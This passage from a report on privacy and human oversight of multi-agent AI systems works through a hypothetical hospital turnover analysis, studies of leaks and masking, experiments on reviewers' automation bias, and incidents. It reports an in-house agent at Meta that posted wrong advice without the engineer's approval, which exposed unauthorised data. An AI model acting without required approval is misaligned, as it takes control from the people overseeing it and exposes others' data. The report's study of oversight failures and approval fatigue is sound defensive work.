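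Measures aimed at the final output do little to reduce leaks elsewhere in the system. In one set of AgentLeak scenarios without attacks, an instruction to protect privacy reduced leaks in the final output from 48 to 19 per cent, but leaks in internal channels fell only from 31 to 29 per cent. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there to 1 per cent but had no effect on leaks in internal channels.

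The simplest remedy is never to fetch the diagnosis, because an agent can't pass on data it hasn't received. The retriever's database account could allow it to read absence dates but not medical fields, and the writer could have access only to a table of totals.

Data minimisation requires someone to know in advance what data the task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, because people state tasks in ordinary language and it may become clear only during the work what data they require. Withholding too much also causes errors, as Yan and colleagues found when they removed their agents' initial evidence. At the hospital, later salary payments would show that 90 nurses who appear to have left still work there, so the critic should see the date of each nurse's last payment but not the amount.

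Access rights must also apply between agents. *A Multi-Agent LLM Assistant for IAM* (Moshfegh, 2026) describes five agents that answer questions about access management at the reinsurer Munich Re. The system enforces access rights by the user's role, but the agents communicate through one shared record. The role check limits what enters that record, but not, by itself, which agents read it.

Software can also trim what agents send to tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that rewriting tool inputs reduced a measure of privacy cost by 81 to 92 per cent across 307 calls. All the rewritten inputs were valid, but this does not show that the agents still completed their tasks.

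### Masking what agents send

If an agent needs only part of a record, software can mask the rest before passing the record on. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this in 120 scenarios. The rate of internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. In 50 other scenarios, a ban on sharing any sensitive data reduced task completion to between 35 and 65 per cent.

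Ogundoyin and Ikram tested software that masks a value only if the recipient has no right to it. It preserved 94 per cent of the permitted disclosures, compared with 21 per cent when the software masked every sensitive value it detected. This comparison uses only 10 of the 405 scenarios, because few permitted any disclosure. Both methods left nearly 30 per cent of the forbidden values readable, almost always because the software did not recognise them as sensitive. It missed descriptions, such as diagnoses and internal notes, far more often than names and addresses.

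The masking in AgentLeak probably did better because it could work from each scenario's list of sensitive fields. The hospital can make such a list for its payroll columns, but not for everything nurses might say in exit interviews.

An analyst can still join masked sickness records to payroll if the software always replaces a given nurse's staff number with the same code. If the code is made with reversible encryption, someone who holds the key can recover the original number to correct an error. Prose is harder to mask. When Ogundoyin and Ikram's software changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", their detector still classed the result as a disclosure.

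### Checking messages against a policy

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Maris*, replace free conversation between agents with messages that have fixed fields, so that software can apply exact rules to them. It works as follows:

1. The developer lists the messages each agent may send and the fields in each.
2. The developer writes rules, such as "mask the telephone number in any patient record sent to the supervisor".
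3. When an agent sends a message, the software stops it and notes the sender, the recipient and the fields.
4. A checking program compares the message with the rules and, where necessary, with earlier events. The software then delivers, masks or blocks the message for each recipient separately.

Because the program keeps a history, a rule can also depend on time. One rule allowed an agent to contact patients only if another agent had queried the patient database within the past hour.

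In one test, four agents selected patients for screening and drafted text messages to them. All the agents shared a group conversation, and in 16 of 20 tasks patient details reached an agent that didn't need them. With Maris, this happened in none of the tasks, and the agents still completed them all. Maris slowed the three systems in the study by 1 to 9 per cent.

The tests were small and used only GPT-4o-mini. Maris's guarantee also covers only the rules as written. If a message has a comments field, the analyst can write "the nurse with depression" there, and a rule about the diagnosis field won't stop it. Developers can have a language model draft the rules, but they need to check the drafts. In a trial with two rules and ten drafts of each, every draft caught the violations, but one would have blocked legitimate work.

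### Running the models locally

An organisation that runs models on its own computers doesn't have to send records to an outside model provider, but it has to maintain the hardware and is limited to models it can run. Running models locally doesn't limit what agents send one another, as the leaks from Ogundoyin and Ikram's local model show. The hospital would still need access limits, and the outside charting tool would still receive the table.

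*Minim* (2026) describes a compromise in which a trusted local filter removes sensitive details that the task doesn't need before an agent sees them. The filter works on structured descriptions of what is on a screen, and *Minim* does not study its use with several agents.

### Oversight makes copies too

A reviewer has to look at payroll rows to find the mix-up between "end of post" and "end of employment", and read the log to find out which agent caused it. But a full log may be the most complete copy of the sensitive data anywhere in the system, since it holds the nurse's row as the retriever fetched it, as the analyst joined it and as the critic received it. A human reader may also do more harm than another agent, because a colleague who learns of the nurse's depression can't forget it when the task ends and may one day sit on a promotion panel.

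Much of this conflict disappears when the hospital asks what each check really requires.

| Question for the reviewer | What the reviewer needs | What software can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did these nurses really leave? | A code for each nurse, the end-of-post date and the date of the last salary payment | Names, pay and sickness records |
| Is the turnover rate right? | The number of nurses and leavers on each ward | All individual rows |
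| Does an interview support the claim? | The passage the report relies on | The name and the rest of the interview |
| Did an agent receive data it didn't need? | The sender, recipient, time and names of the fields | The values in those fields |

The log can follow the same principle. For each retrieval, it could store the query, the field names, the number of rows and a fingerprint of the result, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. A reviewer with the right to see payroll could rerun the query and compare the fingerprints. They won't match if the payroll file has changed since the retrieval, so the hospital would also need to keep a frozen copy of the file in the payroll system, under the usual access rules.

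Some checks require the original rows. The hospital could assign these checks to a payroll clerk who already has access, and let other reviewers unmask a row only after entering a reason, which the system records. It could also delete the contents of messages after a few months and keep the record of who sent what for longer, although errors discovered after the deletion would be harder to trace. El Yagoubi and colleagues took similar precautions in their study. The models that judged leaks saw only one passage at a time, the stored verdicts contained no raw sensitive data, and the researchers kept the traces encrypted.

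Masking can also hide details that reviewers need to spot errors. A clerk checking a list of leavers might recognise the name of a nurse who still works there, but would not recognise a code. None of these studies measured how many more errors reviewers miss when the rows are masked.

A log also has to record accurately which agent did what. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested a clinical research pipeline in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* and found that isolating the agents from one another did not make the log trustworthy until the system authenticated each agent's identity. They advise review committees to ask where each agent's identity comes from, whether the log includes refused actions, and who can read it. They say agents should not be able to read the log, which at the hospital would also remove one way for the writer to come across the diagnosis.

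## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the errors

The calculation for the hospital's chain of five agents used an invented figure of 70 per cent for the share of wrong reports that the final reviewer catches. To measure a real share, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong and record what each reviewer does with them. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where a specialist can supply the right answers.

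### Two agents and 160 patients

Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, tested people working with a small multi-agent system at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The reviewers had to decide from more than two years of clinical notes whether each of 160 patients had developed a skin reaction to immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. This is hard because doctors describe rashes in many ways and a rash can have other causes.

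Software first searched a patient's notes for relevant passages. One agent summarised them and gave a yes-or-no verdict, and a second agent criticised the result. The reviewer saw the verdict and the excerpts it was based on, and could accept or change the verdict. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, inside the hospital group's secure computing environment.

None of the four reviewers was a dermatologist, but all had training in recognising these reactions. Two used the agents and two read the notes unaided. A dermatologist who specialises in the skin problems of cancer patients supplied the reference answers.

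| Measure | Notes only | With the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of patients with a reaction whom reviewers identified) | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity (share of patients without a reaction whom reviewers cleared) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who really had a reaction) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity. Suppose 30 of 100 patients had a reaction, and a reviewer flags 32 patients, 24 of them correctly. Precision is 24/32 = 0.75, sensitivity is 24/30 = 0.80, and

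F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.77

Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond chance. Suppose each flags 40 of 100 patients and they give the same answer for 76. Two people who flagged 40 patients at random would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of them, so

κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.50

The pair with the agents did better on every measure, but their kappa is weak evidence that they checked the verdicts well. Both reviewers saw the same verdict for each patient, so their kappa would have been 1 even if they had accepted every verdict without checking it.

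Each group had two people, so the other differences may also come from who was in which pair. The 160 patients don't solve this, because a more careful pair would be more careful with all of them. Lu and colleagues report that the unaided pair agreed on 76.5 per cent of patients and the assisted pair on 92.6 per cent. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of patients out of 160, so the two members of a pair may not have judged all the same patients.

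The time saved is also uncertain. The text gives a reduction of about half, but a figure legend gives 15 minutes without the agents and 10 with them, a reduction of a third. Both estimates come from what reviewers recalled in a survey afterwards.

The most important number for oversight would be how often the reviewers accepted a wrong verdict, but the published averages don't include it. The agents working alone had a sensitivity of 0.82 on 100 other patients. If they did equally well in the main study, they would have missed 18 of every 100 patients with a reaction, while the assisted reviewers missed 9. The reviewers might have corrected 9 wrong verdicts and left every right one alone, or corrected 15 and changed 6 right ones to wrong. On these assumptions, they accepted anywhere between none and half of the agents' missed cases.

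### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

A better design records what reviewers think before they see the system's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After answering each question, they saw the answer from an assistant called CORA and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

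Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts also make it possible to separate the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at first | Physician right after seeing CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians did much better with CORA than without it when its answers were right, and much worse when they were wrong. Their average improved because CORA was right seven times out of eight. If half its answers had been wrong and the physicians had reacted in the same way, they would have done slightly worse with CORA than without it.

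Chanda and colleagues use two measures that an organisation could apply to its own reviewers. The first is how often a reviewer who was wrong adopts the system's right answer. The physicians did so in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 per cent). The second is how often a reviewer who was right keeps that answer when the system is wrong. The physicians did so in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 per cent), so they didn't follow CORA blindly. In the other 17 cases they gave up a right answer, which fits the definition of automation bias.

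In the other 44 decisions where CORA gave a wrong answer, the physician had also been wrong at first, and none of the 44 final decisions was right. A reviewer can hardly catch an error on a point they don't know. If the hospital's personnel analyst has never learned what "end of post" means in the payroll system, checking more carefully won't help them catch a mistake about it.

### When researchers make the advice wrong on purpose

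Chanda and colleagues could study only the mistakes CORA happened to make, and there were few. Other researchers insert the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

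Physicians whose advice contained errors scored 73.3 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with sound advice. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three cases contained errors, so the loss on those three may have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors can't have affected everyone.

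The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. An earlier mammogram experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same radiologists' readings with right and wrong suggestions. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, so expertise reduced the effect by less than half.

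Error rates of three in ten and one in two suggestions are high, and reviewers may meet errors less often in ordinary work. That could make them either more trusting or less practised at finding errors. These experiments show how people respond to a wrong answer placed in front of them, but an organisation can't use the results to estimate what share of errors its own reviewers catch.

### Overriding without correcting

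People may also reject a system's advice and still fail to remove its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

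The researchers assigned the professionals to one of three groups. The first group worked without a program. The second received grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the third from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. Neither program was a language model. The professionals knew which program they had, and those with the generic one were warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

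Without a program, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one, and they rarely deferred to either. Even when a program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. The conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a program's advice, rather than automation bias.

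This matters for the hospital because IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's work, and by that measure these professionals would look like active overseers. Finding the bias required comparing outcomes for men and women across thousands of choices. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

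Participants showed less independence in a University of Washington study described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They picked three of five candidates to interview and tended to copy the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions. Bias fell by 13 per cent when they took a test of their unconscious associations. The two experiments differ in participants, pay and how they presented advice, so it is hard to say which is closer to a real personnel department.

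### Business users checking a data analysis

Checking an analysis that someone else has planned and calculated is different from diagnosing a patient or choosing an applicant. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied a task closer to the personnel analyst's. Ten marketing and sales professionals read a language model's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. They saw a plain description of the methods and results but not the code. The researchers had checked that each description matched what the code did, so the flaws were in the analysis itself.

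The reviewers worked under favourable conditions. A highlighted note warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, they had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, they did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. Most of the marketing professionals failed to notice that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining why sales peaked on certain dates. None objected that, when asked how to maximise sales, it had considered only levels of spending and other factors that the company had already tried.

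Participants found errors in the text more easily than omissions from it. This suggests that a reviewer at the hospital might question the sentence "we counted every nurse with an end-of-post date" but overlook a report that never mentions transfers between wards. Requiring the writer agent to fill in a line headed "transfers", even if the entry is "not considered", would help.

Ten people are too few to reliably estimate what share of the flaws reviewers catch, and the model was Llama 3.1, released in 2024. But using a newer model would change the number of flaws more than it would change readers' ability to find them.

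### Judging before seeing the answer

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to a view before they see the system's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis first. The other group diagnosed the case, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. In both groups, the AI also compared the physician's view with its own and criticised each.

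Physicians who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice scored 82 per cent and those who saw the advice first scored 85, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who judged first. The trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more mistakes, although its results seem to count against judging first. The researchers had not planted errors in the advice, and the AI alone did at least as well as either group that used it. When advice is mostly good, the order that makes people follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores.

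The experiment did reveal an unexpected problem with having physicians judge first. Their answers went into the AI before it gave its own, and it appeared to copy them, so a second opinion obtained this way is much less independent than it looks. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first.

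The physicians who used CORA had also written down their own answers first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Judging first therefore doesn't always stop reviewers from giving up a right answer, though it does record when they changed their minds. The personnel analyst could use the personnel department's headcount to estimate the number of leavers, and write that estimate down before opening the report. The agents should not see the estimate, because they may adjust their results to match it.

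### Source excerpts and explanations

The reviewers at Mass General Brigham had excerpts from the notes, and engineers at Westermo valued log excerpts highly. Excerpts can help people accept good advice. When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34 per cent if they thought none did.

The same excerpts made wrong answers more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported CORA. The physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that established the answer from passages that were merely about the right disease and drug.

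These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians may have been less sure of their answers in the cases where a wrong citation looked convincing. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether citations did more good than harm. Other kinds of explanation have a similar weakness. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

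In the hospital's report, printing the date of each nurse's last salary payment beside "300 leavers" would help the reviewer, because those dates could contradict the claim. The more obvious excerpt, five payroll rows with end-of-post dates, would look like proof but couldn't contradict it.

The best way to present an analysis is also unsettled. Virk and Liu repeated their test with 18 new participants and broke each answer into numbered steps. In one task, the AI had been asked about prices between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. With numbered steps alone, 8 of 9 readers noticed this fairly obvious flaw, compared with 5 of 10 in the original format. When the text also listed alternative methods for each step, only 4 of 9 noticed it. On four other tasks, readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though the flaws they found had little to do with the alternatives.

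Readers' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them catch errors. Some of Virk and Liu's participants wanted more charts, while the mental health clinicians who helped design the patient dashboard in Zou, Ryu and colleagues' *MIND* (2026) wanted fewer charts and more text. Sixteen clinicians then rated the dashboard better than a conventional one at revealing relevant insights, but this doesn't show that they would notice a false one.

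### A warning light from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used planted errors to test a remedy for automation bias. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

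Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the researchers randomly assigned the cues and knew which advice was wrong. But they tested both cues together, so either might account for the gain. The average also doesn't show what physicians did when the light was green and the advice was wrong.

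That last case would be the most worrying for the hospital. If all three models received the planner's wrong definition of a leaver, the light would probably be green, which would give the personnel analyst another reason not to check.

### Editing the plan

IMDA suggests that editing an agent's plan may be more productive than just approving it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking a trip. One group could add, delete or split steps in the plan, another could correct the agent as it carried out each step, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

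Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two actions in one step so that the agent always missed a transaction. Among people who could edit the plan, 10–13 per cent ended with a correct result, compared with none of those who could not. But editing also damaged plans that had been perfect. On one task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent.

On the three tasks with flawed plans, editing also made no clear difference to how well people's trust matched a plan's quality. Scores for this match ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 out of 1. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they seemed plausible.

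These participants were members of the public who were planning tasks they had only just read about. A personnel analyst knows more about staff turnover than an agent does, and might do better with the definition of a leaver. The hospital could limit the damage by letting the analyst change definitions and sources but having software flag any deleted step. Deletion was the most common edit in the experiment, with 394 deletions compared with 183 additions.

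On a different task, booking a trip, correct results rose from between 3 and 6 per cent to between 22 and 23 per cent when people could correct individual steps while the agent worked. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People can catch an error only at a checkpoint where it is visible, and this one did not show in the plan.

### Fewer requests and planted errors

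In the same experiment, editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in the individual steps increased effort. This gives some support to asking for approval less often, at the points where a mistake matters most. But He and colleagues did not compare frequent requests with infrequent ones, and their participants worked for well under an hour. The experiment can't show how carefully someone reads the fortieth request of the day, or whether errors go unnoticed between checkpoints when there are fewer checkpoints.

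An organisation can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into some reports, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before anyone acts on the reports. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes such a test, in which eight machine learning researchers received the same agent-written paper and code, with 36 errors inserted into the paper. Four of them also had an agent to help them audit it. Everyone received the same errors, so their findings can be compared, but four people per group are too few to measure the audit agent's benefit with any precision.

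The number of planted errors matters too. If the personnel analyst catches 14 of 20, the observed rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 48 and 85 per cent. The hospital would therefore need to collect results over many months. It would also need to plant errors as subtle as the ones it fears, because planting a misspelt ward name would test only proofreading.

Whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert is a separate question. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists followed many wrong suggestions after a run of ten right ones. This is consistent with an unbroken run of good answers making people less careful, but the experiment had no comparison group without that run. Knowing that errors are present is not enough by itself, since it did not keep Virk and Liu's participants alert even with a warning on every task and money at stake.

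### The trial that is missing

In none of these experiments did people review a whole multi-agent analysis of an organisation's records. The Mass General Brigham study is the most similar in its use of agents, but its reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about one patient at a time. *DiscoveryAgent* is more similar in the length of the work under review, but that work is a research paper. A reviewer of the nurse-turnover report would have to decide where to look among a plan, several queries, thousands of rows, a critic's notes and a draft. No study here measures how well people make that choice.

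The experiments also do not compare checkpoints. It would be useful to know whether reviewers catch more errors in an hour spent on the retrieved records than in an hour spent on the final report. None of the experiments follows reviewers over months of routine work, or tests them when rejecting a report has consequences, such as delaying a board meeting.

The hospital could run a small version of this experiment with last year's turnover question. It would prepare one sound analysis and several with a single error each: the wrong payroll field at retrieval, an unweighted average in the calculation, or a claim in the draft that no interview supports. Analysts who hadn't worked on the question would review them. Some would see only the final report, while others would also check the retrieval step. The hospital should record how many errors they catch, how often they reject the sound analysis,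 how long they take and how many colleagues' records they open.

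## Incidents and fact-finding in organisations that use these systems

Apart from experiments, evidence about oversight in everyday work comes from regulators' inquiries, usage records and incidents. Very little of it concerns teams of agents, so it is more useful for understanding how people check systems than for judging the systems themselves.

### Recruiters who approve without deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on how employers use automated tools to choose between job applicants. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many of these employers are probably making solely automated decisions, which have no meaningful human involvement. Most of them believed their tools only supported a human decision.

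According to the report's *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers. It met some by video and corresponded with the rest, read their privacy notices and risk assessments, and watched some demonstrate their tools. It judged that 16 were likely to be making automated decisions. Typically, a tool scores each applicant for "fit", based on written answers or a skills test, and a hiring manager then selects candidates from a dashboard. The ICO does not describe any of these tools as a team of agents.

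The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains how a decision can be automated even though a person makes the final click. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is told in training to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, though the green candidates may well get a real human decision.

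The number of applicants makes this hard to avoid. The chapter *Key findings* mentions a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At three minutes each, a manager would need 500 hours to read them all. If the tool marked 1,000 applicants green and the manager read only those, the work would take 50 hours, but the company would reject 9,000 people on the score alone. Employers use these tools to save that time, so a manager who read everything would lose much of the benefit.

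An audit trail that records only who clicked would show a named manager rejecting all 9,000 applications. It would be more useful to record whether the manager opened the answers first, and how often a candidate scored red goes through. If none ever does, either the scores are very accurate or nobody is questioning them. Reading a random sample of red applications in full would help show which is true.

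The hospital's turnover report could have the same problem. A manager might read only the pages on wards with high turnover, and so miss a mistake that made a troubled ward look normal. The personnel analyst could guard against this by checking a few randomly chosen wards that look normal each time.

The ICO also says that human work on designing a scoring model is not enough, because it happens long before the decision about a particular applicant. Approving a method once may therefore be a good way to control a monthly calculation, but it does not involve a person in each decision about a nurse or an applicant.

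Because these employers thought a person was deciding, they had not set up the safeguards that apply to automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection. All 16 agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. The ICO had picked employers it expected to be using such tools, so 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for British employers in general. The inquiry was a voluntary review of processes, not an audit, and did not examine how many suitable applicants the tools had rejected.

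### What usage records show

Anthropic can see how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, because the software records every approval and interruption. In early 2026, the agent asked before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

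Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption is an act of oversight. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls from systems that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. These figures may be too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved. However, the figures also exclude any review that took place later, outside the recorded exchange.

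In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions for danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless.

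A better test is what people do with a harmful request. The website Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's own test, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the screening software stopped 937. People stopped roughly 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping, so a comparison that favours its own software warrants some caution. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is direct evidence for asking people less often.

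Users reject the agent's plans far more often, 39 per cent of the time. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through other approval requests. They may also reject a plan because seeing it written out changes their mind about what they want. In either case they are reacting to the plan's contents, which supports asking the personnel analyst to approve one plan instead of forty queries.

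The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what approving it would do. For example, a request to run a script gives the script's name but not its effects. The hospital's software should therefore ask "Give the analyst agent every nurse's diagnosis?" rather than "Join sickness to payroll?" All 290 reports describe something going wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

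People outside software also approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve actions individually accepted 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task (40.3 per cent). Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission policy in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who approved actions individually.

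The habit of approving without reading probably carries over from coding to other office work, but the case for watching and interrupting applies less well there. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it, and that supervision may develop differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Nothing crashes when the hospital's retriever picks "end of post", so a person watching the agents has no reason to interrupt. Interrupting also cannot protect a diagnosis that has already reached an outside charting tool.

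Anthropic argues against rules that require approval for every action, and its figures on fatigue support that. But for the hospital, a few mandatory checkpoints before agents combine or send out records would be safer than relying on someone to intervene.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. According to letters the department released, the report cited two books and an article that did not appear to exist. It also gave a real article the wrong title, and the journalist questioned whether that article supported the point Deloitte cited it for.

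Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance has released. The client had agreed that a ChatGPT-based tool could be used to analyse computer code. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. These tools introduced the errors. They were answering single requests for text, so the errors did not come from several agents working together.

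Deloitte wrote that it had trained its staff to compare all AI output with the sources, and that their review corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, however, the chief executive of Deloitte's Australian firm apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letters don't show whether reviewers looked up the references and missed the false ones or never looked them up.

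The timing may have contributed, since the team had already completed its analysis when it used the tools for what seemed to be clerical work. The hospital would run the same risk if the writer agent tidied up the turnover report after the personnel analyst had approved it. The last check has to cover the version that goes out, and software can help by listing every change since the previous approval.

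Deloitte carried out a second review under its chief risk officer, corrected the references and the court summary, and added a description of the code analysis tool to the report. It said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. By December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government also planned new contract clauses that make contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, and require them to be open about using it, according to the Oberon Review, an Australian newspaper.

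### An agent's advice at Meta

According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent in March 2026 to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

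The engineer and the employee who acted on the agent's advice could each have stopped this incident. The engineer should have seen the answer before anyone else did, but the agent could post without waiting. An instruction to ask first works as a checkpoint only if the software enforces it. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a Meta spokesperson says the employee knew that the answer came from a bot, and that other checks would have prevented the incident. A label on the reply was evidently not enough to prompt those checks.

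The spokesperson also stressed that the agent only answered a question. The hospital's agents could do harm in the same way, through a manager who believes their report. The Verge reports that Meta resolved the access problem but doesn't mention any change to how Meta's agents get approval.

### A confidentiality label that stopped working

The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault involved a single chat assistant and no approval step. Organisations can label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps labelled items out of Copilot's answers. In early 2026, a coding error let Copilot use labelled emails in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February.

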